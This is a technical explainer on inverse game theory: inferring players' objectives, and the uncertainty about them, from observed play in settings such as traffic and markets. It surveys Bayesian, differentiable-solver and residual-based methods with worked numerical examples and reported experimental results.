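# Inferring other agents' objectives from their behaviour in games, with a measure of uncertainty

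## What it means to infer objectives from observed play

An inverse game is the problem of finding the unknown parameters of a game, usually what the players want, from a record of how they played. A game here is any situation in which decision-makers' results depend on one another's choices, such as traffic at a junction or an auction. Ordinary game theory works in the opposite direction, from what the players want to what they will do. Inverse game theory is useful in practice because people's objectives often can't be measured directly. A self-driving car at an intersection can measure an oncoming car's position and speed, but not whether its driver intends to go straight or turn left. Similarly, economists can record what buyers purchase, but not how much they value it.

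A few seconds of driving are rarely enough to determine what the driver wants, so much of the recent work estimates a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single objective.

### Players, objectives and equilibria

A player is anyone who makes choices in the game, such as a driver meeting another at a junction. An objective is the quantity that a player tries to make as large or as small as possible. Economists usually write it as a utility, which players maximise, and roboticists as a cost, which players minimise. A commuter's cost might be minutes on the road plus money spent on petrol. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each car in a simulated intersection a cost with three terms: the squared distance from its goal, a small penalty for accelerating and steering, and a steep penalty for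 coming closer to the other car than a set minimum. The unknown part is the other driver's goal position, a pair of coordinates. Such unknown numbers make up the objective parameter, written θ. The observing agent is the one that infers θ and then has to act.

A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. An open-loop strategy fixes every action in advance, as when a driver decides now on every movement of the wheel and the brake for the next few seconds. A feedback strategy is a rule that reacts to the current state, such as "brake whenever the car ahead is within twenty metres". *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rule a policy and defines it as a mapping from states to actions. A player facing opponents who use feedback strategies has to consider how its current move will change their later ones. That makes the game much harder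 to solve, so most work on motion planning uses open-loop strategies. In practice the robot computes a new plan every few moments and carries out only the beginning of each, so it does react to events, although each plan does not account for future reactions.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Driving on the left in Britain is an everyday case: a lone driver who switched to the right would only be worse off. The equilibrium is "generalised" when one player's options also depend on the others' choices. Two drivers cannot both take the last parking space, so one driver's choice removes an option from the other's list and does not merely make it less attractive. In symbols, let τᵢ be player i's strategy, τ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, Jᵢ the player's cost, and gᵢ a function that is non-negative when the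 strategy is permissible. Player i's best responses are then

Sᵢ(τ₋ᵢ) = the τᵢ that minimise Jᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ; θ), subject to gᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ 0,

and the players are in equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. If gᵢ does not depend on τ₋ᵢ, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, which studies yield-or-go encounters between simulated cars, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) point out that human play often departs from Nash predictions. A quantal response equilibrium allows for such departures. It is an equilibrium of noisy players, who choose better actions more often but not always. For example, a commuter might usually take the faster of two roads and pick the slower one mostly on days when the difference is small. In the most common version, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λ u(a)),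 where u(a) is the player's expected utility from a, given the others' noisy play, and λ is a rationality parameter. The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches the best reply as λ grows.

Noise of this kind can help an observer. For any two actions a and b, the formula gives ln[P(a)/P(b)] = λ[u(a) − u(b)], so the frequencies indicate how much better a is than b, whereas a perfectly rational player's choices reveal only which is better. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove a similar result for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They show that the follower's utility can be learned more efficiently when the follower is noisy.

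### From behaviour back to objectives

The forward problem is to compute players' behaviour from their objectives. An equilibrium solver does this by taking the parameters θ and returning an equilibrium. The inverse problem is to infer the objectives from observed behaviour, assuming the players were at or near an equilibrium of a game whose parameters the observer doesn't know.

The single-agent version of the problem is older and is known as inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse optimal control in control engineering. The aim is to find a reward function under which one agent's observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. Researchers have used it to build helicopter autopilots and to model which routes drivers prefer. It treats any other agents as part of the environment. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) explain in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* that this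 fails when several agents adapt to one another. What is best for each agent then depends on what the others choose, so optimality is no longer defined for one agent alone, and some notion of equilibrium has to replace it.

A small invented example makes the failure concrete. Two drivers approach an unmarked crossing at speeds v₁ and v₂, in metres per second. Each has a preferred speed, θ₁ or θ₂, and each dislikes the danger that arises when both come fast:

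J₁ = (v₁ − θ₁)² + v₁v₂ and J₂ = (v₂ − θ₂)² + v₁v₂.

Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives the best responses v₁ = θ₁ − v₂/2 and v₂ = θ₂ − v₁/2. If both drivers prefer 15, both end up driving at 10, and neither gains by changing speed alone. An observer who ignores driver 1 sees driver 2 hold a steady 10 and wrongly concludes that driver 2 prefers 10, when driver 2 would drive at 15 if driver 1 were not on the road.

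A more careful single-agent method could treat driver 1's speed as a fixed part of the surroundings, and here it would recover the correct value of 15. But the method runs into trouble when driver 1 is the observer and has to act on the result. Suppose driver 1 is now in a hurry and prefers 18. If driver 1 predicts that driver 2 will carry on at 10, and then optimises, the answer is 13. But driver 2's best response to 13 is 8.5, so driver 1 then does better by going faster, and so on until the two settle at 14 and 8. Jain and colleagues point out that a player cannot simply predict the others and optimise in response, since changing its own strategy may change the prediction. It has to solve for both together. Real traffic is harder still, because drivers slow down for what they expect others to do next, and a recording of the past few seconds does not contain those expectations.

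### Bayes' rule with a game inside it

Suppose the observing agent has some behaviour on record and wants to know which objectives could lie behind it, and how probable each is. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, write the answer as Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

Here y is the observed behaviour, for example noisy readings of another car's position and velocity over the last ten time steps. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the objective parameter before the observing agent takes y into account. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of observing y if the objective parameter were θ. The term p(y) is the overall probability of y, averaged over all values of θ according to the prior, and dividing by it makes the result add up to one. The left-hand side, p(θ | y), is the posterior, which is the distribution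 over the objective parameter after the agent has taken y into account.

So far this is textbook statistics. The game enters through the likelihood, which in this line of work usually has the form

p(y | θ) = N(y; h(T(θ)), Σ).

T is the equilibrium solver, so T(θ) is the set of trajectories that the players would follow if θ were correct. The function h extracts from them the quantities that the sensors measure. N is the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and Σ describes how large the measurement errors tend to be. To score a candidate θ, the observing agent solves the whole game as if that θ were correct, compares the resulting motion with the readings, and gives a low score if only a large measurement error could reconcile them. The formula also assumes that the players reached the equilibrium that the solver returns. A game may have several equilibria, which Lin and colleagues count among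 the main difficulties that games bring to the inverse problem.

In the two-driver example, driver 1 knows its own preferred speed, 15, but not driver 2's, θ. It measures driver 2's speed as 10, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2. Solving the two best-response equations together gives T, under which driver 2 travels at (4θ − 30)/3 at equilibrium. The value of θ that makes the measurement most probable is 15, which is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). Suppose driver 1 also knows that people on this road tend to prefer about 12, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives a posterior centred on 13.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The value at its peak, 13.5, is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

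Both 15 and 13.5 are point estimates, meaning single values with no statement of uncertainty. They differ because the MAP estimate uses the prior and the MLE does not. With a uniform prior, which favours no value over any other, the two estimates are the same. The posterior contains more information than either estimate. For example, it gives a probability of about 8% that driver 2 prefers a speed above 15, and a cautious driver 1 might care more about that than about the most probable value.

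The arithmetic is easy in this example because the prior is given, the solver reduces to a straight line, and every curve is bell-shaped. Liu and colleagues list problems that arise in realistic games. One is that the prior is usually unknown. At a road junction, for example, nobody knows in advance how the drivers' destinations are distributed, and traffic recordings do not include the drivers' intentions, so the observing agent must learn p(θ) from behaviour as well.

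The normalising term, p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ, is also intractable. The integral runs over every possible value of θ, and evaluating the likelihood at any one value means solving a game. If θ is one driver's goal position and the observing agent tries a hundred values for each of its two coordinates, it has ten thousand games to solve. For the goals of three drivers, the same grid requires a trillion games, and a robot in traffic has only a fraction of a second to solve them.

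The prior and the posterior can have several peaks. If a driver may be going straight or turning left, the distribution has a peak at each destination and very little probability between them. A single Gaussian fits this distribution poorly because its mean may fall between the destinations, where the driver is not heading. A MAP estimate gives only one of the two destinations.

### Where the problem came from

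In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference, which infers a buyer's preferences from their purchases. Each purchase gives an inequality that the buyer's utility must satisfy, so further purchases narrow the range of possible utility functions. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) gave the modern statement of the problem for games in *Computational Rationalization* and named it the inverse equilibrium problem. They considered single-agent inverse optimal control inadequate because it captures only one reward function and does not account for competitive or cooperative motives.

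Waugh and colleagues replaced optimality with regret, which is how much a player could expect to gain by deviating from its part while the others kept to theirs. They worked with correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players and none gains by departing from it, as with drivers who obey a traffic light. Regret alone does not determine the players' objectives, because any behaviour looks rational if the reward for everything is zero. They therefore required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every utility function that is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel. Many predictions meet this condition, and their method picks the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond the condition itself.

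They tested this on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose among four routes home, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. The method neared its best accuracy after as few as 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred eventually did better, but only after about 10,000 observations. With few observations, the method also beat single-agent inverse optimal control trained separately for each driver, which is direct but small-scale evidence for treating the drivers jointly. When they changed the game, such as by adding a highway or an eighth driver, they could still predict behaviour from the learned weights. Across four altered games, the prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) ranged from 2.97 to 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model, roughly 2.7 for the true behaviour and 6.8 for uniform guessing. The simulated drivers played a correlated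 equilibrium with utilities of the assumed form, so the test measures the method's performance when its assumptions hold. An extended version, *Computational Rationalization* (2013), shows that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the players were near a Nash equilibrium, the prediction is too, with at most double the error.

How hard is the inverse problem for a computer? Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, found that it can be easier than the forward one. Let p(a) be the probability with which the players produce the joint action a. At a correlated equilibrium, for each player i and each pair of actions j and k,

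Σ p(j, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. In words, a player whose part is to play j does not gain by playing k instead. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequalities, with the extra requirement that the players choose independently, and this requirement makes it hard to compute even for two players. An observer who already has p, however, faces inequalities in which only the utilities are unknown, and those enter linearly. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, finds utilities that fit.

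The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, which complicates inference. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore restrict themselves to games described by a few parameters, such as congestion games, where a driver's delay on a road depends only on how many others use it. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) summarises the condition they need as, roughly, that the players' expected utilities can be computed efficiently. If the observer also has to work out the structure of the game, for example which players affect which, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also assume that the observer knows the equilibrium probabilities themselves, whereas a robot has only a few seconds of noisy tracking data.

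Later work covers a wider class of games. Goktas and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of games that unfold over time, including cases where the observer has only samples of play. But *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods as either limited to specific games or poor at handling many players.

None of these methods assigns probabilities to the objectives. Kuleshov and Schrijvers come nearest, since their inequalities define the entire set of utilities that fit, though the set does not rank them by probability. They suggest using this set to judge how confident to be in a model's assumptions. Lin and colleagues took a Bayesian approach early, in a paper that develops a formulation they had first published in 2013. They placed a prior on the rewards of a two-player zero-sum game and derived the posterior from the observed strategies,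 but computed only its peak, a MAP estimate.

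## Fitting a single best objective by differentiating an equilibrium solver

Finding the single best-fitting θ takes far less computation than finding a whole posterior. A search can start from a guess, solve the game for that guess, compare the result with the observed behaviour and adjust the guess. It might need to solve perhaps a few dozen games, instead of the ten thousand in the grid for one driver's goal, if each comparison also shows which way to adjust θ and by how much. This information comes from a differentiable equilibrium solver, a program that computes both an equilibrium and how it shifts when θ changes slightly.

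### Differentiating an equilibrium

Take two players who each choose a position on a line. Player 1 chooses x and wants to be near zero and near player 2. Player 2 chooses y and wants to be near player 1 and near a target of its own, θ. Their costs are

J₁ = x² + (x − y)² and J₂ = (y − θ)² + (y − x)².

At the minimum of a smooth cost, its derivative with respect to the player's own choice is zero. After division by two, this gives one condition for each player:

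2x − y = 0 and 2y − x − θ = 0.

Each condition contains the other player's choice, so the solver must solve them together. The solution is x = θ/3 and y = 2θ/3. If θ is 1.2, player 1 chooses 0.4 and player 2 chooses 0.8. An observer who ignored the interaction would estimate player 2's target as 0.8, a third below its true value of 1.2.

In this example the derivatives are obvious from the solution: x moves by 1/3 and y by 2/3 for each unit of θ. Realistic games have no such formula, but the solver can get the derivatives from the conditions themselves. Write v for the pair (x, y) and F(v; θ) for the left-hand sides of the two conditions. F is zero at every equilibrium, so when θ changes, v must move in such a way that F stays at zero. That requires

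(∂F/∂v)(dv/dθ) = −∂F/∂θ.

This is implicit differentiation. In the example, θ appears only in the second condition, with a coefficient of −1, so the formula becomes

2(dx/dθ) − dy/dθ = 0 and 2(dy/dθ) − dx/dθ = 1.

The answers are again 1/3 and 2/3. In general, the calculation requires solving one system of linear equations at a solution the program has already found. The alternative is to change each number in θ slightly and solve the game again, which requires computing one extra equilibrium per number.

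Suppose an observer measures only player 2's position and gets 0.8. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that minimises (y − 0.8)², where y is the equilibrium position for that θ. The slope with respect to θ is 2(y − 0.8)(dy/dθ). Starting from θ = 0.6, the solver gives 0.4 for player 2's position and the slope is −0.53, so θ should rise. If each step moves θ against the slope by half its size, the estimate goes to 0.87 and then 1.01, and after ten steps it is within 0.002 of the correct 1.2.

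### Limits on what the players can do

Cars have a maximum acceleration and must keep a distance from one another. Limits like these change both the equilibrium and its derivatives. If player 2 cannot go beyond y = 1, then with θ = 1.8 it stops at 1 instead of settling at 1.2. Its cost would still fall if it could go further, so the derivative of the cost is not zero and the second condition above fails.

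A mixed complementarity problem (MCP) is a form of the equations that allows for this. Each unknown zⱼ has a lower bound ℓⱼ, an upper bound uⱼ (either may be infinite) and a function Fⱼ. At a solution, one of the following holds for each unknown:

- zⱼ = ℓⱼ and Fⱼ ≥ 0
- ℓⱼ < zⱼ < uⱼ and Fⱼ = 0
- zⱼ = uⱼ and Fⱼ ≤ 0

If Fⱼ is the slope of a player's cost, the last line describes a player at an upper limit whose cost would keep falling if they could go past it. With θ = 1.8, the equilibrium is x = 0.5 and y = 1, and player 2's slope (halved, as before) is −0.3.

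Changing θ from 1.8 to 1.81 leaves both players where they were, so both derivatives are zero, and the same is true at every θ above 1.5. The search can therefore get stuck. Suppose the observed y is 0.8 and the search starts at θ = 1.8. The predicted position is 1, but the slope is 2 × 0.2 × 0 = 0, so the search never moves, although θ = 1.2 would fit perfectly. Starting from several different values is a simple safeguard, but it requires solving more games. It would not help if the observed y were 1, because every θ from 1.5 upwards would fit equally well. Flat likelihoods of this kind are a general problem for inverse games.

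At θ = 1.5, player 2 reaches the limit but would gain nothing by passing it, so the constraint is called weakly active. The derivative is undefined there because y falls at a rate of 2/3 if θ decreases slightly but stays at 1 if θ increases. In *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022) treat a weakly active constraint as either active or absent. In the example, treating it as active gives a derivative of zero, which stops the search, while treating it as absent gives 2/3, which lets the search continue downwards. They found no weakly active constraints in 100 simulations of a game between two robots. They also never encountered a linear system without a unique solution, for which they would use a least-squares solution. The choice of treatment does not affect a search stuck well above 1.5, where the derivative exists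 and is correct.

### From two positions to whole trajectories

In a driving game, each player chooses a trajectory, which may contain hundreds of numbers. In this earlier paper, Liu and colleagues let player i choose its states Xⁱ (such as positions and velocities) and controls Uⁱ (such as acceleration and steering) to minimise a cost Jⁱ that depends on θⁱ. The states and controls must satisfy the equations of motion, which determine each state from the previous one and the controls. They must also satisfy private limits, such as a top speed, and shared limits, such as a minimum distance between cars.

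Each of these constraints adds an unknown called a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the player's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For player i they are

∇Lⁱ = 0, h = 0, and 0 ≤ g ⊥ λ ≥ 0, with Lⁱ = Jⁱ + μᵀh − λᵀg.

The equations of motion are h = 0 and the limits are g ≥ 0, with multipliers μ and λ respectively, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the player's own states and controls. The symbol ⊥ means that, for each limit, either g or λ must be zero. For example, if a car is well below its top speed, raising that limit would not improve its objective value, so λ is zero. This condition fits the MCP form, with λ as an unknown whose lower bound is zero and g as the function paired with it.

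Stacking every player's KKT conditions produces a single MCP, whose unknowns are all the trajectories and multipliers. A standard MCP solver finds them together, and the implicit differentiation works as it did for two positions. Liu and colleagues choose to give all players the same multiplier for a shared limit, which makes them equally responsible for keeping their distance. With separate multipliers, there could also be equilibria in which one driver does most of the swerving.

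First-order conditions only concern small changes, so they identify local equilibria, in which no player gains by adjusting its plan slightly, though a player might still gain from a larger change. For example, a driver passing a parked van may have a locally best plan on each side of it, and a solver that starts with a plan on the left will usually return one on the left even if the right is quicker. The conditions can also hold where a player's cost is at a local peak, so the solver should check the curvature afterwards. Liu and colleagues accept local equilibria because finding global ones is generally intractable.

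The behaviour the solver predicts for a given θ therefore depends partly on where the solver started, and the derivative describes only how one local equilibrium shifts as θ changes. If the other driver is going around the van on the opposite side from the one predicted, gradient descent may distort θ to fit a difference that has nothing to do with what the driver wants.

### Fitting the conditions to a recording

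An observer with a complete and exact recording doesn't need an equilibrium solver. The observer can substitute the recorded states and controls into the KKT conditions and find the θ that brings the left-hand sides, or residuals, closest to zero. In the two-player example, only the residual 2y − x − θ contains θ, so the estimate is 2y − x. If each cost is a weighted sum of known features, the unknown weights and multipliers enter the conditions linearly. The problem is then convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and it splits into a separate problem for each player.

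The residual method is sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose an outside observer measures x and y with independent errors of standard deviation σ. The residual estimate, 2y − x, then has a standard deviation of about 2.2σ, while the maximum likelihood estimate, 0.6x + 1.2y, has a standard deviation of about 1.3σ. The residual method is less precise because it takes the measured x as exact, whereas maximum likelihood uses it as further evidence about θ. Player 1's position carries this evidence because it depends partly on player 2's target.

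Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, keep the KKT conditions but stop applying them to the raw recording. They treat the true trajectories as unknown too, and solve

maximise p(observations | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0,

where x and u are now all the players' states and controls, λ the multipliers, and G the stacked first-order conditions. The result is a set of objectives together with an equilibrium that belongs to them and comes as close as possible to the readings. The sensors need not record everything, since the equilibrium conditions supply the missing speeds and controls. The method also never solves a separate game for each trial θ.

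However, the problem is no longer convex, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, because θ multiplies the states in the KKT conditions and both are now unknown. The search can therefore end in a local optimum that depends on its starting point, and Peters and colleagues start it from a smoothed version of the recording. If the recording is perfect, x and u are known and the problem reduces to the linear equations of the residual method. In their simplest example, Peters and colleagues require the weights to be positive and add up to one. This excludes the all-zero objective, which Waugh and colleagues also had to rule out.

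Peters and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation where two cars had to reach fixed goals without colliding. Each car had five unknown weights, for reaching the goal, keeping away from the other car, avoiding high speed, steering gently and accelerating gently. They generated 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels, 880 in all. For the residual method, they first estimated the missing or noisy values by smoothing. Without noise, both methods recovered the weights. As the noise grew, the residual method's estimates worsened quickly, and in 104 of the 880 cases it returned weights for which the game could not be solved. When the sensors recorded position and heading but not speed, this happened in 218 cases, about a quarter. The constrained method had no such failures.

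The gap was wider for prediction. Each method had to infer the weights from the first 5 to 15 steps of a 25-step encounter and predict the next ten steps. The constrained method predicted better from 5 steps than the residual method did from 15. This is because the constrained method can continue the game beyond the last observation, while the residual method has to assume that the game ends there. In one case, a car turns left early to stay clear of another car that it will meet later. The constrained method can explain the turn by a modest penalty on closeness that only becomes important later. The residual method can explain it only by an enormous penalty, so it predicts that the cars will rush away from each other.

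The residual method was faster, as expected for a convex problem. The constrained method also worked in a five-car highway scenario, where it used the last five seconds of data to predict the next ten. The cars in all these tests played the kind of game that both methods assume, so the tests measure robustness to noise and missing data, but not to a wrong model of the drivers.

### Gradient descent through the solver

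The formulation of Peters and colleagues does not include inequality constraints such as a speed limit or a hard minimum distance. Adding them would put complementarity conditions inside the optimisation problem, and few tools can handle that. Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the MCP solver deal with the constraints. What remains is an unconstrained search over θ:

maximise p(observations | X(θ), U(θ)),

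where X(θ) and U(θ) are the trajectories and controls that the solver returns. The chain rule gives the gradient, with implicit differentiation providing the one difficult factor. An earlier method had differentiated through a game in a similar way, but only for potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change strategy.

They built the search into a planner that ran in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the planner used the last ten observations, which covered one second of motion, to improve its previous estimate of the other players' objectives with at most 30 gradient steps. It then solved the game with the new estimate and applied the first control from its own plan.

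The first test was a pursuit in which one robot had to stay close to another without knowing where the other was heading. In 100 simulated runs, the planner using the differentiable solver collided twice, as did a version using the equilibrium-constrained method. A planner that assumed the other robot would keep its current velocity collided 13 times. In the remaining runs, the differentiable solver converged on the true goal faster than the equilibrium-constrained method and with a smaller error.

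The harder test was merging from a ramp onto a busy road, where the other cars' preferred speeds and lanes were unknown. The comparison included another planner that solved the game but assumed each driver wanted to keep its initial lane and speed. The averages below are from 100 runs of each planner with seven cars.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Error in objectives | Error in predicted trajectory (m) | Time per plan (s) |
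| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differentiable solver | 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| Equilibrium-constrained estimate | 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 0.63 |
| Game with objectives guessed from the start | 8 | 2.44 | 8.18 | 0.031 |
| Constant-velocity prediction | 43 | none inferred | 3.07 | 0.027 |

Assuming constant velocity predicted the other cars' trajectories much better than a game with badly guessed objectives, yet it led to five times as many collisions. Part of the reason may be that the constant-velocity planner often found no permissible plan, because its predictions did not allow for other cars making room. This happened 848 times over the 100 runs.

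A good prediction over a short horizon is weak evidence that the inferred objective is right. In the first two rows, the equilibrium-constrained estimate of the objectives was about four times as far from the truth as the other estimate, but it predicted the trajectories almost as well. The contrast was stronger with three cars, where the errors in the objectives were 2.39 against 0.41 and the trajectory errors were 1.32 against 1.29 metres. The equilibrium-constrained baseline ignored the inequality constraints when it inferred the objectives, so it probably compensated for them by inferring odd preferred speeds.

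The planner was fast enough for three cars but not for five. Each plan took 0.081 seconds with three cars, within the 0.1-second time step, and 0.29 seconds with five. Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to propose a first guess for θ, by passing the gradient back through the solver into the network. This cut the computing time for seven cars by more than 60% with little loss of performance, but planning would still have taken longer than 0.1 seconds. On a real wheeled robot that had to follow either another robot or a person, with only one objective to infer, planning took an average of 0.035 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

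### What speaks for a point estimate

These results make a reasonable case for stopping at a single estimate. Finding one takes little computation, with the seven-car planner needing about 23 gradient steps on average for each decision. The estimate is also easy to interpret, because an engineer can read an inferred preferred speed of 28 metres per second and notice if it is absurd. Existing planners can use it without modification, since a game with one value of θ is an ordinary forward game, whereas planning with a distribution requires additional methods.

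A point estimate can still be accurate. In the two-player example, a single reading of y with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives θ with a standard deviation of 0.15. A hundred independent readings reduce this to 0.015, and a full posterior would then add little to the estimate. The merging tests offer some support too. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the merging car's cost between their planner and one given the true objectives. However, the same was true of the equilibrium-constrained version, which estimated the objectives poorly and had more collisions, so average cost is evidently not very sensitive to these problems.

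The argument depends on rich data. Sampling one second of constant-speed driving a hundred times reduces measurement noise, but it does not produce a hundred independent readings, and it gives no information about a turn the driver has yet to begin. Liu (2023), in *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, went on to build a variational autoencoder around the same solver for such ambiguous cases.

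### Players who react, and players who are noisy

The methods so far assume open-loop strategies. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, give an example where this assumption matters. One player wants to lure another to a particular point, while the other wants to catch the first. With the same cost functions, the players follow substantially different paths depending on whether they use open-loop or feedback strategies. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of strategy will therefore attribute the difference to the players' objectives.

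Feedback equilibria are harder to compute and therefore harder to differentiate, so Li and colleagues approximate the gradient. A forward solver repeatedly replaces the game with a simpler one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, whose feedback equilibrium is easy to compute. Once the solver has converged, they differentiate the equilibrium of the last simple game with respect to the cost weights. The exact derivative would also include how the simplification itself changes with the weights, which they leave out. In their tests, the approximate gradient still reduced the error steadily on average.

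They simulated one car guiding another towards a lane, with the speeds hidden and nine consecutive time steps missing from the recording. At ten levels of noise, their method recovered costs that predicted the cars' motion better than an earlier version of the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues did. It also predicted better from starting positions that were not in the data. But the simulated cars used feedback strategies, which put the open-loop method at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to assume the right kind of strategy, but it doesn't show which kind is right for human drivers.

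Li and colleagues also prove that different objectives can produce identical motion. Two players push a single quantity x towards zero, so that x at the next step is x + u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their pushes. Over three steps, player 1 minimises the sum of Q₁x² + u₁² and player 2 minimises the sum of Q₂x² + 2u₂², up to a common factor, with the push terms left out at the last step. If x starts at 1, it moves to about 0.34 and then to 0.14 when Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1. It moves in exactly the same way when Q₁ is ½ and Q₂ is 2, and the two cases match from every starting point, because player 1 pushes less and player 2 makes up the difference. An observer who sees only x cannot tell the two cases apart, however accurate or extensive the data, but measuring each player's push would distinguish them. Gradient descent will return one of the two answers, depending on where it starts. A penalty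 on large weights can favour one of them, but that choice comes from the penalty rather than from the players' behaviour.

Another line of work replaces the exact equilibrium with a probability distribution over behaviour. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign to each possible trajectory, from the point of view of player i, a probability proportional to

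exp(θᵢᵀμᵢ),

where μᵢ contains the totals of the player's features along the trajectory, such as energy spent or distance from a goal, and θᵢ contains the weights on them. Costly trajectories are possible but less probable. Among all distributions with the same average features as the recordings, this one has the highest entropy. The estimate is the θᵢ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Although the method works with probabilities throughout, they describe how the players behave. The result for θᵢ is still a point estimate.

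Computing these probabilities exactly would require integrating over all possible trajectories, so Inga and colleagues approximate the cost by a quadratic function around each recorded one. The approximation requires complete recordings of states and controls. For feedback games, they must also estimate the other players' control rules beforehand, which is easy when the rules are linear but can be difficult otherwise.

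The method was tested on a simulated beam with a ball on it, which two players tilt together. Player 1's largest weight was 20, on the ball's position, and player 2's was 10, on the beam's angle. From a noiseless open-loop recording, the method estimated these as 19.7 and 9.97. Some of the smaller weights were less accurate: player 1's weight on the beam's angle was estimated as 2.35 instead of 1. In a feedback version of the game with linearised motion, the estimate of that weight was −0.375, which would mean that player 1 preferred a tilted beam. Still, each quantity in the reproduced motion never differed from the original by more than 1.3% of that quantity's largest value.

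Noise affected Inga and colleagues' feedback version most. When the noise was about a tenth the size of the signal, the worst error in the reproduced motion was around 2% for the original open-loop game and 30% for the feedback game. The extra step of estimating the control rules is a plausible cause, since errors there carry over into the weights.

### Choosing one objective when many fit

When a whole range of objectives explains the data equally well, most of these methods return whichever one the search reaches first. Cui and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, replace this accident with a stated rule. They consider games in which every player's utility is a weighted sum of known functions and the observer sees all the actions. For an observed equilibrium x̂, the weights ϑ must satisfy

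Σᵢ ∇Uᵢ(x̂; ϑ)ᵀ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) ≤ 0 for every permissible x,

where the gradient is over player i's own action. In words, no permissible change of action starts off by raising a player's utility. Each alternative x rules out some weights. What remains is a convex cone, a set of directions that all start at zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing about behaviour.

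The rule is to choose the incenter of the cone, which is the direction furthest in angle from its boundary. With two weights, the cone is a wedge, and if the data allow any direction between 20° and 60°, the incenter is at 40°. Small errors in the observations move the boundary, and the incenter still fits after larger movements than any other direction would.

Finding the incenter is a convex problem, but it has one constraint for every alternative action, so it has infinitely many when actions are continuous. Cui and colleagues therefore turn the constraints into a penalty that depends only on the worst violation for each observation, and reduce that penalty step by step. If no weights fit exactly because the players are only approximately rational, the method still gives an answer by looking for the weights with the smallest violations.

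They tested the method on economic games with known answers. In one, two firms set prices, and the task was to recover the demand for their products from 500 observed equilibria. They repeated this for 50 randomly chosen sets of weights. The best version of the method had a mean error of 0.663 in the normalised weights, compared with 0.979 for the best competitor. In a game where three firms chose how much to produce, the errors were 0.562 and 1.089. Besides the incenter, the best version used prior knowledge about the mathematical form of the utilities, so the incenter does not account for all of the improvement, although the version without that knowledge also beat the competitors. On a 76-link model of the Sioux Falls road network, the competing methods needed too much computation to run, so they compared the method only with random weights.

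An error of 0.663 after 500 noiseless observations is still large. If the normalisation scales each set of weights to length one, this error corresponds to an angle of about 39° between the estimated and true weights. The incenter is a sensible choice for an observer who must name one objective and has no reason to favour any part of the cone. But the method puts no probabilities on the cone, so the incenter is not the most probable objective. Nor does the incenter show how wide the cone was, since a wedge from 39° to 41° has the same incenter as one from 20° to 60°.

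## When behaviour does not reveal the objective

A wide range of objectives can remain plausible when the agent would behave in nearly the same way under all of them. This can happen for several reasons, each of which calls for a different response from the observer.

### Why behaviour can be uninformative

Sometimes an agent's objective has not yet affected its behaviour, as when a driver who plans to turn left has not started braking. Watching for another second or two will reveal the driver's intention, but the observing agent may have to commit to its own move before then.

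At other times, a constraint or another agent stops the agent from doing what it wants. A lorry with a 90 km/h limiter does 90 whether its driver wants to do 95 or 120, and a car in a queue moves at the speed of the queue. Player 2's upper limit had the same effect in the earlier two-position game. Waiting for more observations helps only if the obstruction goes away.

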